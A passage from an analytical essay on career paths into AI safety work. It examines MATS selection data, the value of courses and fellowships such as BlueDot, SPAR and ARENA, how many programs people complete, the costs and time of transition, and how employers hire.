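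The analysis used the AUC (area under the curve) to measure how well each of three answers on the form predicted who ended up ranked. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen ranked applicant has a higher value for that answer than a randomly chosen unranked one, with ties counted as half. An AUC of 0.5 means the answer is useless as a predictor, and 1 means it is perfect.

| Answer on the form | AUC, all applicants | AUC, last stage of the empirical track |
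|---|---|---|
| Agreement with MATS's own ordering of AI risks | 0.646 | 0.612 |
| Years of involvement in AI safety | 0.597 | 0.573 |
| Number of kinds of involvement ticked | 0.525 | 0.518 |

The measure in the bottom row comes closest to counting earlier programs, and it is barely better than chance. By contrast, streams ranked 15.1 per cent of the applicants who agreed most closely with MATS about which risks matter, and 3.8 per cent of those who agreed least. That fits Jacob's experience at the Lateral Workshop. If MATS used the score to screen people, however, the screening itself caused part of this difference.

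The conclusion that counting someone's AI safety programs adds little goes slightly further than the figures support. The form counted kinds of involvement, so someone who had done SPAR twice would score the same as someone who had done it once. It also gave a weekend course as much weight as a year of research. People with strong research records from elsewhere have less need for these programs, so they may tick few boxes and still get in, which could hide a benefit to other applicants.

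A breakdown by program would be more useful, but the fault in the form prevented it. People who ticked "research program" saw the follow-up questions about courses, and people who ticked courses saw the ones about research programs. The names of courses and programs are therefore unreliable for anyone who didn't tick both, and the analysis omits them. As a result, it can't show whether a BlueDot certificate, ARENA or SPAR improved anyone's chances.

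Referees mattered more than earlier programs. MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* found that streams ranked 19.6 per cent of applicants who had a referee from an AI safety organisation and 7.2 per cent of those who didn't. The comparison is unfair because MATS collected references only after the first screening, and many of the people without such a referee had no references at all. Excluding everyone with no reference on file raises the second figure to 8.9 per cent, still less than half the first. Applicants would naturally ask a mentor from an earlier program for such a reference, but the analysis doesn't separate mentors from employers and other contacts. If mentors explain much of the gap, an earlier program helps applicants through the mentor's opinion of them, and someone who finished it without impressing the mentor would gain little.

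It is less clear that applicants with such a referee are better researchers. MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* looked at 86 fellows from the previous round. Mentors gave those with a referee from an AI safety organisation an average rating of 7.65, against 7.31 for the others. For the 59 fellows who also had scores from MATS's central reviewers, adding information about the referee to those scores did not improve predictions of mentor ratings. Applicants with an academic referee in machine learning were more likely to be selected in 2026, but fellows with one received lower ratings in the earlier round, 7.18 against 7.67. With so few fellows, either difference in ratings could be due to chance.

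Applications generally don't predict mentors' ratings well. In MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, features such as education, a coding test and reviewers' scores together explained 8, 34 and 26 per cent of the variation in ratings in three rounds of 55 to 67 fellows each. The data only cover people MATS admitted, which makes any feature that helped them get in look less predictive than it is. Even so, selectors this uncertain about performance have reason to look for extra information, such as an earlier program, but little basis for knowing how far to trust it.

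### A certificate or a paper

*Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers* offers no data for its claims that a BlueDot certificate helps with later applications and that research output counts for much more than a line on a résumé. Other programs are selective, so an applicant might want an advantage, but that doesn't explain why this certificate would provide one. If most serious applicants to MATS have done an introductory course, the certificate does little to distinguish them. It could matter more for ML4Good, but ML4Good also accepts wide reading as a first step into the field, so the certificate only makes an applicant's preparation easier to check.

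Taking a course may well help applicants through what it teaches them. Someone who has spent 25 hours discussing AI risks should find it easier to explain the field's priorities to the Lateral Workshop, or to rank the risks in an order MATS agrees with, but so should someone who learned the same things from podcasts. Once its form records program names correctly, MATS could test whether the certificate has a separate effect by comparing applicants who had been through BlueDot with those who hadn't but did equally well on the question about risks.

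The claim about output has better support. MATS scored applicants to its empirical streams by weighting research skills at 50 per cent, technical execution at 35 and soft skills at 15. The formula has no separate term for earlier programs, but it multiplies the research score by 1 if the applicant's experience was directly related to the streams they applied to, by 0.85 if it was adjacent and by 0.6 if it was distant. A SPAR project on a relevant subject could therefore raise the score a lot, but so could the same project done outside any program. The program's name could still have influenced the language model that graded the applications, and nobody seems to have tested whether it did.

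The composite score also predicted the streams' choices far better than the number of kinds of involvement an applicant ticked. Its AUC was 0.82 among all applicants, but that figure is inflated because the score decided who reached the streams. Among those who reached them, the AUC was 0.68, compared with 0.518 for the number of kinds of involvement. The score covers more than finished work, so this is evidence that research and technical ability count for more than the number of activities on a form, but it doesn't show that one paper counts for more than one place at ARENA.

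The roadmap ranks a forum post or preprint lowest, followed by a paper at a machine-learning conference, then one at a leading conference. It gives extra credit for being first author and less credit for a workshop paper. Relying on conference reviewers this way is a reasonable shortcut for a mentor with a hundred applications, but a mentor who read the preprint might prefer it to the conference paper.

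How well publications predict performance at MATS is also uncertain. The overview of the MATS studies calls publication record the most consistent signal across rounds, but the detailed study found that no feature was a strong predictor in all three rounds. In MATS's *Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?*, four reviewer scores, including one for publication record, together explained 16 per cent of the variation in mentors' ratings in one round and 18 per cent in the next.

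BlueDot agrees with the roadmap that finished work counts most. It reports that hiring managers at governments, non-profits and AI companies all called an excellent project one of the strongest signals in an application, and that most AI safety organisations are "not credentialist". BlueDot runs a project course, so it has an interest in this being true. It also issues certificates, so it might have been tempted to exaggerate their value, but it didn't.

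### The letters to rejected applicants

The readiness grid grew out of a complaint that many programs send everyone they reject the same letter. Its author and some colleagues gathered the rejection letters they had received from about 20 organisations, including MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and Constellation, and used Claude to look for common features. An update in September 2026 added several more. Almost half of the letters recommended BlueDot, more than recommended any other organisation. Many also recommended publishing something or working in public, and nearly all recommended applying again.

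When a fellowship rejects someone and suggests a BlueDot course, that doesn't necessarily mean the course would have changed the decision. BlueDot is free and suits almost anyone, so it is easy to recommend in a letter to hundreds of strangers. The letters also reach people who have already done its courses. The author describes how frustrating it is to hear "just do BlueDot" again and to feel stuck at the starting gate. For those people, the course had not been enough, and whoever wrote the letter had not taken their record into account, though the reviewers may have done so when they read the application.

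Rejection letters that distinguish between applicants are better evidence. The author sorts rejected people into four groups: near misses, people who need more skills, long shots, and people who applied to the wrong track. ML4Good has seven versions of its letter, including one that invites overqualified applicants to teach. *AI fellowship rejection letter templates and lessons*, by the same author, includes two letters for a new introductory fellowship in Lisbon. The one for near misses assumes that the reader has "most likely worked through the introductory courses already" and suggests more advanced options and a hackathon where they could produce something to show. If that assumption is right, introductory courses are so common among the strongest applicants, even for a beginners' fellowship, that having done one can't be what gets a person admitted.

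The advice to apply again is easier to check. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* found that streams ranked 15.2 per cent of people who had applied before and 6.2 per cent of those who hadn't. It attributes most of the gap to the early stages, but the figures for the empirical track don't support this. On that track, returning applicants were about one and a half times as likely as first-timers to reach the last stage. Among those who reached it, streams ranked 25.9 per cent of returning applicants and 14.6 per cent of first-timers, a larger relative advantage than in the earlier stages.

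Some of those people may have attended SPAR or ARENA between applications, and others may have written a paper or only learned to fill in the form better. The most discouraged presumably didn't reapply, which would make reapplying look more effective than it is. MATS asked only whether people had applied before, so it can't tell how close they came to getting in the first time or what they had done since.

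## How many programs do people complete, and does this lengthen the path into work?

Most people who get into a competitive AI safety fellowship seem to do only one. The best figures come from Christopher Clay, a mathematics student at Bristol who checked the LinkedIn profiles of 647 participants and alumni of nine fellowships by hand. *Where do AI safety fellows go?* reports that 139 of them (21.5 per cent) had done at least one other fellowship. Eighty (12.4 per cent) had done one earlier and 72 (11.1 per cent) did one later, so 13 (2 per cent) must have done one both before and after.

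Clay chose fellowships that could plausibly lead straight to a job. They include the Talos Network, which prepares people for policy careers in Europe; Tarbell, which trains journalists to cover AI; and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank.

| Fellowship | Profiles | Did one before | Did one after | Did either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 218 | 33 (15%) | 15 (7%) | 45 (21%) |
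| GovAI | 118 | 15 (13%) | 12 (10%) | 24 (20%) |
| ERA | 84 | 8 (10%) | 17 (20%) | 25 (30%) |
| Pivotal | 67 | 8 (12%) | 10 (15%) | 17 (25%) |
| Talos | 62 | 11 (18%) | 12 (19%) | 20 (32%) |
| Apart | 52 | 6 (12%) | 9 (17%) | 11 (21%) |
| PIBBSS | 31 | 5 (16%) | 3 (10%) | 8 (26%) |
| Tarbell | 21 | 1 (5%) | 0 | 1 (5%) |
| IAPS | 12 | 4 (33%) | 0 | 4 (33%) |
| Total | 647 | 80 (12%) | 72 (11%) | 139 (21%) |

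The rows add up to 665, presumably because some people attended two of the nine and Clay counted them once in the total.

MATS fellows were twice as likely to have done another fellowship before MATS as after it, while the reverse was true for ERA fellows. Clay calls ERA a feeder and expected this to surprise people, since ERA is about as competitive as most of the others. One reader who had applied to several of these programs was less surprised, having found MATS and GovAI more senior than Pivotal, ERA and Talos. The figure for Tarbell may be low because its graduates leave with real work experience. The fellowship lasts a year and includes nine months in a newsroom, according to *Newsletter 20*, a list of opportunities in the field. But the data include only 21 Tarbell graduates.

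### What the profiles leave out

Clay published these figures between August 2025 and February 2026. Clay built the database during a summer project and answered readers' questions about it after announcing a separate post on the talent pipeline, which came out in August 2025. A copy of the dataset post was online by 12 February 2026. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026), an evaluation specialist's audit of 17 programs, gives the publication date as January 2024, which is almost certainly wrong. January 2026 would fit if the auditor got the year wrong.

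Clay doesn't define "another fellowship", but the numbers show that it covers more than the nine in the table. Thirty-three MATS fellows had an earlier program and 15 a later one, which makes at least 48 moves into or out of MATS. Clay also lists the ten pairs of programs with the most people moving directly between them, in either direction:

| Pair | Links |
|---|---|
| MATS and SPAR | 13 |
| GovAI and ERA | 13 |
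| MATS and AI Safety Camp | 9 |
| GovAI and IAPS | 9 |
| MATS and ARENA | 7 |
| GovAI and Talos | 7 |
| MATS and ERA | 6 |
| Apart and SPAR | 5 |
| GovAI and Pivotal | 4 |
| MATS and Talos | 4 |

MATS has six links with ERA and four with Talos, and can't have more than four with any of the other six fellowships, or the pair would be higher on the list. That allows at most 34 moves, well short of 48. The rest must involve programs outside the nine, and SPAR, AI Safety Camp and ARENA are the obvious candidates. So Clay seems to have counted at least one bootcamp and the part-time fellowships, but not introductory courses. Thousands of people have taken a BlueDot course, so one would surely be on the list if Clay had counted them.

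The link counts are rough, though. There are nine links between GovAI and IAPS, but only four of the 12 people in the IAPS row had done any other fellowship. Clay may have counted some moves twice, once for each program.

Several things make the shares too low. The sample includes people who were still on their fellowship and couldn't yet have done another. If they made up a fifth of the profiles, which is only a guess, then about 14 per cent of the people who had finished went on to another fellowship, compared with 11 per cent of the whole sample. People also leave programs off LinkedIn, and Clay thinks they are much less likely to list the junior, less competitive ones. That affects the "before" column most, because SPAR and ARENA would normally appear there. Repeats of the same program are probably missing too. A commenter had found that on average 10 per cent of each MATS cohort had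 done MATS before, and a group that large would have been at the top of the list of links.

The profiles also miss many alumni, which biases the share who did several programs upward. Clay estimates that they cover between a third and a half of all alumni. A reader pointed out that MATS claims 446 alumni, while Clay's data includes 218, and suspected that many of the missing people had left the field and no longer thought MATS worth mentioning. Someone who did one fellowship and then went back to ordinary software work would be missing from the data. The programs people leave off their profiles probably have a larger effect, biasing the share downward, but nobody has checked a sample of profiles against the programs' own records.

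### How many people climb the ladder

About 85 per cent of the MATS profiles list no earlier program such as SPAR or ARENA, which suggests that people don't usually work through these programs in sequence. If half the people with an earlier program had left it out, the share with one would be 30 per cent, or 40 per cent if we add everyone who had done MATS before and assume no overlap, which is still a large minority. The 13 links between MATS and SPAR amount to 6 per cent of the MATS profiles, even if every one of those people did SPAR first.

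Clay thinks these fellowships mostly take people from outside the "standard fellowship stream", which seems right for the mentored programs. But this doesn't show how many fellows had taken an introductory course, and nearly all of them could have.

Some people also take programs out of the usual order. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* quotes a MATS alumnus who was working on a project at AI Safety Camp and had just finished an introductory fellowship on risks of extreme future suffering. Both programs usually come before MATS, but a researcher who wants to change subject may need an introduction to the new one. People also disagree about the order. In a comment on *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, a former participant placed the camp before both MATS and ARENA, because ARENA's students had more experience and were surer that the field suited them. The 2026 roadmap places the camp after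 ARENA.

Fellows in the same ERA cohort can have very different backgrounds. ERA's *Our Summer 2026 Fellows* (2026) lists a former machine-learning engineer who had been through BlueDot and an Oxford undergraduate who had already done research with Redwood Research. ERA's *Our Summer 2025 Fellows* (2025) lists someone who had led an AI Safety Camp project and brought the same research to ERA, and a lawyer with an engineering degree who had worked in government and industry. Pivotal's *9 weeks of mentored AI safety research in London* describes fellows ranging from an 18-year-old undergraduate to a software engineer with 20 years of experience. These people probably don't all need the same preparation.

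Programs could replace such examples with counts, since most of them ask applicants about their background, but they mainly publish information about jobs and research output. Pivotal names GovAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Google DeepMind among its alumni's employers but doesn't say how many alumni did another program on the way. AI Safety Camp is the only one of the 17 programs in the audit that commissioned an external assessment and published it in full. The assessors warned that participants were already interested in AI safety and might have got into research without the camp. That caveat concerns whether the camp helped them enter research, rather than which programs they took along the way.

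### Adding up the months

The time a route takes depends on how many programs a person completes. The table below gives the time spent in programs for three routes: doing everything the roadmap describes, including two part-time fellowships; doing ARENA and one full-time fellowship; and applying directly for jobs. The figures use three months for each part-time fellowship, as at SPAR, and ten weeks for the full-time one, as at MATS.

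| | Every rung | Bootcamp and fellowship | Direct application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two BlueDot courses | 2 to 11 weeks | none | none |
| ARENA | 5 weeks | 5 weeks | none |
| Two part-time fellowships | 26 weeks | none | none |
| Full-time fellowship | 10 weeks | 10 weeks | none |
| Time in programs | 43 to 52 weeks | 15 weeks | none |

Choosing Astra, which lasts five months, would add about 12 weeks to either of the first two routes. The full ladder involves less work than its length suggests, because SPAR takes only 5 to 20 hours a week. If ARENA and the full-time fellowship each take 40 hours a week, the full ladder takes 785 to 1,175 hours, or roughly five to seven months of full-time work.

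Waiting between programs takes nearly as long as the programs themselves. Someone who starts the BlueDot strategy course at the beginning of September 2026 and gets into every program at the first attempt could finish ARENA's ninth round on 6 November. The next SPAR round would run from February to May 2027 if SPAR keeps to its 2026 calendar. A second part-time project could run from September to December, and a fellowship on Pivotal's calendar from February to April 2028. This route takes about 20 months, nearly half of it between programs. The technical BlueDot course fits easily into one of the gaps. The shorter route, with ARENA in October and Pivotal in February, takes a little over six months, of which 14 weeks are in programs.

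Early application deadlines lengthen the wait. Talos wanted applications by 25 October for a program that started on 28 January. Someone who applies that far ahead while still in another program can list their admission to it but often can't show the finished project. Since selectors seem to care more about research output than program names, it may be worth missing a round to finish the paper first.

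Rejections can add more time than all the programs together. If someone had a hypothetical one-in-three chance of getting into some fellowship in each round, with two rounds a year, they would need three rounds on average, which takes a year longer than getting in on the first try. People can improve their odds by applying to several programs at once, but the wait to reapply is longer when a program runs annually. In 2023, ERA ran its summer fellowship once a year, so applicants who narrowly missed a place had to wait twelve months for the next one.

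The roadmap estimates that the path takes a year or more in the median case. That falls between the lengths of the two routes, and would fit someone who does one part-time project and one full-time fellowship with the usual gaps, or who takes the shorter route and fails once. It is far below the 20 months for the full ladder, which suggests the estimate assumes that most people skip or overlap some steps.

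Finishing a fellowship doesn't always mean starting a job. According to Pivotal, about 70 per cent of recent fellows continued on funded extensions of up to six months. MATS accepted 36 of 50 applicants into a four-month extension in 2024. Five months after the extension ended, three of the 18 people who answered a follow-up had no employment, and many more were doing independent research. Whether an extension counts as part of the path into work is partly a matter of definition, because people paid a stipend to do safety research full time are already doing the work, though without much job security.

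It's much harder to say whether the path is getting longer. Clay's data are a snapshot, and finding a trend would require comparing the time from first program to first job for people who started in different years. LinkedIn profiles have dates, so someone with access to the dataset could try this. Some changes have shortened the path, notably a shorter introductory course. Others could lengthen it, such as falling acceptance rates and the growing number of programs a person might feel obliged to try. There is a good case that the path is long for some people, but the claim that it has got longer for the typical entrant rests mostly on impressions.

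### A second fellowship

Clay thought it inefficient that more than a tenth of fellows did another fellowship afterwards, since none of the nine fellowships is meant to be much more advanced than the rest. If fellows need another fellowship before they can get a job, either the first one didn't prepare them well enough or there weren't enough jobs.

A reply under *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* describes a fellowship as money and mentorship for people changing careers. Some of them will need three months of support and others six, so a second fellowship may just be three more months of funded transition. Another commenter compared doing several fellowships to undergraduates doing several internships at different companies before they graduate.

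The reply is persuasive on the length of the transition, because the number of fellowships is a poor measure of time. Someone who does nine weeks at Pivotal and a six-month extension appears in Clay's data with one fellowship, while someone who does eight weeks at ERA and ten at MATS appears with two, despite having spent about half as long. Two fellowships may also be better than one long one if the person changes supervisor or subject and gets references from both fellowships.

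It is less persuasive about the reasons. Another commenter wondered how many people take another fellowship mainly for the funding and would do just as well with a grant. A few of the 16 respondents to a MATS survey at the end of the 2024 extension were unsure whether joining MATS again was their best realistic option. For them, the second fellowship would be a way to stay in the field while looking for work. Clay's figures don't distinguish these people from those who had more to learn. To do that, we would need to know whether people applied for jobs between programs and what happened.

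People who do a second fellowship also take places that could have gone to newcomers. The 2026 audit quotes an estimate by Weronika Żurek, who reviewed the field's hiring needs, that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows would graduate from research programs this year. If 12 per cent of them had already done a fellowship, they would account for 240 to 300 places. Those places aren't wasted if the returning fellows do good research, and a mentor may reasonably prefer someone who needs less supervision.

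One likely reason people do repeated fellowships is a shortage of people to supervise juniors in permanent jobs. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and concluded that organisations lacked senior researchers who could mentor new staff. Organisations responded by hiring very selectively, and AI was making this worse by raising the standard people must meet to contribute usefully. Under these conditions, another fellowship place adds a candidate for permanent jobs without adding a job. A shortage of either money or mentors would leave candidates queuing for jobs, and career changers in one discussion disagreed about which was the constraint. One argued that the field lacks the money for more jobs, while others thought that money was plentiful and that good mentors and careful assessment were scarce.

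A commenter on *AI safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised for researchers* preferred longer bootcamps, both because they would give people more context and because finishing one would signal more commitment. Building skill through more context may well be a good reason to lengthen an eight-day camp. But lengthening it to signal commitment follows the kind of reasoning that produces waste in Spence's model, and a longer bootcamp would also exclude more people who can't take the time off.

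### Economics and biomedicine

Two academic fields have been through something similar on a larger scale. In economics, many applicants to leading American doctoral programs now first spend one or two years as full-time research assistants, usually for a professor or at a central bank. In these jobs, called predocs, they learn to handle data, see how research is done, and get a letter from an economist whose judgement the admissions committee trusts. Predocs closely resemble mentored AI safety fellowships, including in how much the referee matters. Once a good share of applicants have such a letter, an equally able student without one looks weaker and may decide to do a predoc too, even if the doctorate demands no more than it used to.

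But a predoc is usually a salaried job that lasts longer than a full sequence of AI safety courses and fellowships, and it leads to five or more years of further training. Doctoral programs also admit students once a year and have similar requirements to one another. AI safety employers hire all year and vary widely in what they want, which should make it easier to get hired without completing the expected programs.

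The better-known cautionary example is the biomedical postdoc, a position taken after the doctorate that was meant to prepare scientists to run their own laboratories. Far more people hold these positions than will ever get a faculty job. Shulamit Kahn and Donna Ginther's *The impact of postdoctoral training on early careers in biomedicine* (2017), which used a long-running American survey of people with doctorates, found that those who did a postdoc gave up roughly a fifth of their earnings over the first 15 years after the doctorate, compared with people who went straight into other jobs. Employers outside academic research generally paid no premium for the experience, so those who later moved to industry didn't make up for their several years of lower pay.

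The finding that applies best to AI safety is that a postdoc's value depends on the career that follows. A postdoc is close to compulsory for a research professorship but has little financial value for most other careers. A research fellowship may similarly be worth a lot to someone who wants to join a research team and very little to someone who wants to run an organisation's finances. The size of the loss doesn't carry over, because postdocs commonly last for years, while most AI safety fellowships last two to five months, and a former fellow who joins an AI company may earn far more than before. Kahn and Ginther also compared people who had chosen different careers, and those who did a postdoc may have cared less about money to begin with. Pay is also a poor measure of the loss for some AI safety applicants, who would accept a lower salary to work on the problem and mainly lose time.

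### Who pays for the transition

For most people, the main costs are the unpaid bootcamp, the months between programs, and the risk that nothing follows. The full-time fellowships are less expensive for participants because they pay stipends. Pivotal's, for instance, works out at around £2,900 to £3,900 a month. The total cost depends heavily on when a person leaves a regular job. Someone can keep working through BlueDot and SPAR and give up only evenings. Someone who resigns to attend ARENA in October and then waits until February for a fellowship has to pay for four months of living expenses.

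Stipends also affect who can take part. In a MATS alumni survey with a response rate of 46 per cent, 30 per cent said that they would have participated without a stipend. The audit uses this figure to argue that many fellows were so motivated that they would have entered the field anyway. The figure also suggests that most participants would not have taken part without pay.

Some programs take longer but let participants keep their salaries. TARA teaches the ARENA curriculum on Saturdays in cities in Asia and Australia. It lasts 14 weeks, nearly three times as long as ARENA. *Yanni Kyriacos's Quick takes* says that it is for people who can't relocate or pause their careers. Counting months alone can therefore be misleading, since a parent with a mortgage may find the longer program easier to take.

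Generalists in operations, communications or design have fewer paid programs to choose from. *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* (Marais, 2026) describes six months of trying to move into the field from freelance web design. Marais took an introductory course on effective altruism, had two career advice calls, and worked unpaid for two AI safety organisations, redesigning an events page for one and the whole website for the other. People at a conference then advised Marais to become more visible and to signal alignment, meaning agreement with the field's aims. Marais then finished a short BlueDot course and applied for the longer one. By June 2026 Marais had promising leads but no contract, and commercial work had become "a side project" that paid the bills.

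Marais thought this took far too much effort. Marais had also heard of people being exploited, because many want to work on AI safety, free work is often the way in, and the cause makes sacrifice seem natural. Karen Maria Alston, who had followed a similar path from communications, asked whether the field was selecting for people who could afford a long period of uncertainty over those who could contribute most. One of her career mentors was leaving because they had family obligations and needed an income. Marais wondered in reply whether some of this selection was appropriate in a field that relies on a few donors. Someone who can't cope with uncertainty may be unhappy at a non-profit with a year's funding, but a long unpaid transition mostly selects for people with savings, who don't necessarily tolerate uncertainty well.

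Another commenter, who works in public affairs, questioned whether the field is short of generalists. They argued that if demand were so high, people wouldn't have to work unpaid for months to get a job, and that the situation sounded more like publishing, which is famously hard to enter. Ben West, who was trying to hire generalists, accepted that it would be more accurate to say the field is short of highly skilled ones. He also doubted the common advice to write in public, and thought people should show success at the work they want to be hired for. This seems sensible, but people usually need to have had an operations job before they can show success at operations.

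All of these people were still trying when they wrote. People who gave up early or found work within a month are less likely to post about it on a forum, so we can learn from these accounts how hard a long transition can be, but not how common it is.

### The case for not applying

In *Stop Applying And Get To Work*, Pauliina argues that people in this position should stop applying and start doing the work. Pauliina began a full-time transition in March 2025 and spent about seven months mainly applying for jobs and fellowships, while the number of competing applicants rose at "a preposterous rate". Positions described as entry-level had become almost impossible for beginners to get. Applying, and learning to apply better, trained Pauliina to look competent, which is a different skill from being competent. Pauliina argues that people who expect very powerful AI within a few years don't have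 time for this.

The alternative is to choose the risk one most wants to reduce, find one to three measures that might help most, and write to the people already working on them with a specific offer, prepared well enough that they only have to accept it. Pauliina's example of a low-risk start is spotting mistakes on an organisation's website and offering to fix them. An organiser who had encouraged the post gave the example of Bryce Robertson, a volunteer who had been helping competently with a set of online resources for the field. The organiser eventually handed Robertson the organisation that ran them.

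The advice assumes, as Pauliina says in the comments, that someone who does a great job as a volunteer is more likely to get hired or funded than someone who applies from scratch. There is good reason to believe this, since the organisation has seen the volunteer work. Yet Marais had done much the same thing for six months and was still looking for a contract. Even an organisation that is very happy with a volunteer can lack the money for a salary.

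Pauliina limits the advice to people who are self-motivated, have been struggling to get in, expect AI to advance quickly and have a sufficient financial safety net. Much of the readers' discussion was about the safety net. One thought people needed at least six months' more savings than they planned to use, and another thought anyone with dependants should concentrate on earning. A third pointed out that living this way makes it hard to find a partner and start a family. The organiser had worked full-time on AI risk for five years without a salary, and considered that acceptable. Several others recommended a few hours a week alongside a job, which costs much less and still produces something to show.

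Another objection was that a volunteer can improve a website without anyone's permission, but lobbying usually requires contacts and credentials, and an inexperienced person who tries it can do harm. Technical research falls in between, since anyone can run a small experiment at home, but few people can judge without a mentor whether it was worth running.

Unpaid work is still partly a signal, because some of its value to an applicant comes from what other people infer from it. But it can be more useful than another round of applications, since a volunteer who redesigns a website has helped somebody even if no job follows. For someone who needs a salary, though, a paid fellowship is a more affordable way to spend the same three months, even if it is their second.

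## Do employers use program admission as a filter?

Few employers seem to reject applicants just for not having done an AI safety program. Many do look for signs that an applicant knows the field, and a program is an easy one to recognize. But they most value having seen an applicant's work up close, or hearing from a trusted colleague who has, and fellowships create many of those opportunities.

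An employer who rejects every application that doesn't list a known program is using admission as a filter. An employer who reads every application but ranks MATS alumni higher is favouring the credential, though applicants without it can still catch up with a good paper or work test. An employer who hires a fellow after supervising them for four months knows far more about them than a CV could show, so the program's name hardly matters. But employers can supervise only the fellows someone has admitted, so admissions decisions can affect who gets hired even if no employer looks for a program on a CV.

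### What employers told interviewers

The most detailed account of technical hiring comes from MATS's 23 interviews, which John Teichman conducted and wrote up. He spoke mostly to founders, hiring managers and team leads at AI companies, non-profits, think tanks, public bodies and funders. He calls the result a synthesis of impressions and gives almost no counts. He did fewer interviews about governance than about technical work.

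In these interviews, applicants benefited most from having worked directly with the employer or from a strong endorsement by a colleague with an established reputation. Both counted for more than credentials, job interviews or even publications. Ordinary academic references carried little weight because "every professor says their students are brilliant".

In September 2025, the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours published *Survey results*, based on answers from 38 people who run organisations in the field. Asked about the best ways to build skills, they named BlueDot's courses most often, followed by the Talos fellowship, MATS, GovAI's fellowships, ERA and Pivotal. This list is weak evidence about hiring, because a leader may recommend a BlueDot course to newcomers without checking whether applicants have done one. Several respondents came closer to describing what they accept. They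 said that talented people, or people with one to three years of relevant experience, could get enough AI context from a BlueDot course or a fellowship for most jobs, except in technical research. They didn't say that a course or fellowship was necessary. They also strongly recommended doing work in public, so that employers can see what a person can do.

BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* draws on conversations with hiring managers in research, policy and communications. They wanted people with a strong track record who could lead work without much help. Applicants didn't need years of experience in AI safety, but they had to explain in their own words why the work matters, and ideally to have made career choices that fit those reasons. While inviting readers to take its strategy course, BlueDot adds that employers see the course as a strong signal of motivation,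 but it doesn't say how many of the managers said so.

MATS and BlueDot both run programs, so they have an interest in the answer. MATS benefits if employers need fellowships to observe people, and BlueDot benefits if an existing career plus a short course is enough. However, both also report findings that run against their interests. Employers told MATS that three-month projects are often too short to show whether someone can work independently, and the managers who spoke to BlueDot mostly wanted experience that no short course can provide.

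The clearest evidence that some employers look at program participation comes from interviews conducted in 2026 with 18 experienced professionals trying to move into AI safety and seven organisation leaders and talent specialists. The two interviewers were trying to make the same move themselves. Five interviewees on the hiring side described screening questions that were meant to test applicants' values but mostly tested how well they knew the community: which events they had attended, which programs they had done, and whether they used the right vocabulary. People seldom pick these things up in a career outside the community. The interviewers don't report what happened to applicants who gave the wrong answers, so it is unclear whether the questions screened outsiders out or only favoured insiders.

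Fellows themselves think the credential helped. When MATS surveyed its alumni in the third quarter of 2025, 123 people replied. Of these, 32 said MATS had helped by improving their research or technical skills, 30 by strengthening their résumé, 24 by giving them professional connections and 21 by getting them a reference from their mentor. Skills were the most common of these answers, although the unsigned commentary on the survey concludes that alumni credited them less often than connections and credentials. Alumni who are doing well were probably more likely to reply, and respondents could only guess why an employer had picked them. Still, it is odd that they mentioned the résumé more often than the reference, given what employers told Teichman. Both groups could be right if employers often use résumés to choose whom to interview and then use references to choose whom to hire.

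None of these studies followed real applications or compared similar applicants with and without a program, and employers may describe their hiring as more thoughtful than it is. One organisation in the 2026 interviews received 670 applications for a single special-projects post. Estimates of the time a recruiter spends on each applicant ranged from 30 seconds to about five minutes, so reading all 670 would take between about six and 56 hours. A recruiter with 56 hours of reading has good reason to look for familiar program names, whatever they would tell an interviewer about credentials.

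### Why employers prefer people they have seen at work

MATS traces this preference to the same shortage of supervisors that limits the number of permanent jobs. A senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before the mentoring gets worse, so a hire who needs constant help takes attention away from others. Money doesn't fix the shortage quickly, because an organisation that grows too fast overwhelms its senior people. Employers therefore try hard to avoid hiring mistakes, and look for candidates who have already shown someone the employer trusts that they can work with little supervision.

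Suppose, with invented numbers, that a good hire is worth 10 to an organisation. An applicant known only from a CV has a 40 per cent chance of working out, and a former fellow whom the employer has supervised has an 80 per cent chance. If the organisation loses only 2 on a failed hire, the applicant with the CV is worth hiring, with an expected value of 2.8. If the loss is 8, because a failed hire ties up a scarce supervisor for half a year, that expected value falls to minus 0.8 and the organisation does better to leave the post empty. The former fellow is still worth 6.4. Scarce supervision therefore raises the chance of success the employer needs from 17 to 44 per cent, even if it has no particular preference for credentials.

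AI tools may be making junior hires need more supervision. According to the MATS interviews, experienced engineers notice when AI-written code is badly designed, while junior ones often accept it and produce tangled code that someone has to rewrite. Organisations expected to need fewer people for junior technical work within two to five years. This is a forecast, and a reader who asked how the predictions in MATS's 2024 report on hiring had held up was told that MATS had not formally checked.

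The shortage of supervisors explains hiring in technical research well. It also implies that employers should want experienced outsiders who need little supervision, even if they haven't completed a program, and BlueDot's hiring managers said they wanted such people. It doesn't explain why some larger organisations with enough supervisors still couldn't hire. Teichman attributed this to internal limits on headcount.

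The shortage of supervisors also doesn't explain much about why employers rely on personal connections to fill operations posts, which don't usually depend on a senior researcher's time. The two people behind the 2026 interviews had earlier gathered seven interviews and one written reply, mostly from field-building and governance organisations. Nearly everyone said or implied that hires for operations and similar roles usually came through someone the organisation already knew. Employers' trust in their own networks, or a lack of time to assess strangers, may matter as much as the shortage of supervisors.

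### Fellowships as long work trials

Employers can run their own fellowships to see people at work before hiring them. Anthropic tells applicants to its program that job offers aren't guaranteed, but strong performance may show that a fellow would suit a full-time role. In earlier cohorts, between 25 and 50 per cent of fellows received an offer. By Anthropic's count, more than 200 people have taken part since early 2025.

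The Alignment Research Center's *Researcher (expression of interest)*, an advertisement from 2025, states the purpose of a trial more explicitly. The centre is a non-profit with four permanent researchers who do mostly theoretical work on alignment. It uses visiting posts of one to three months to judge whether someone should stay, and expected to invite between a third and a half of its visitors to stay. It was also willing to hire people directly, but probably only those with a research record it could easily assess. Candidates didn't need to have worked on alignment before. For its theoretical stream, the centre set a three-hour take-home test, followed by a phone call and a day of interviews. An employer can evidently rely heavily on seeing people work without considering which safety programs they have done.

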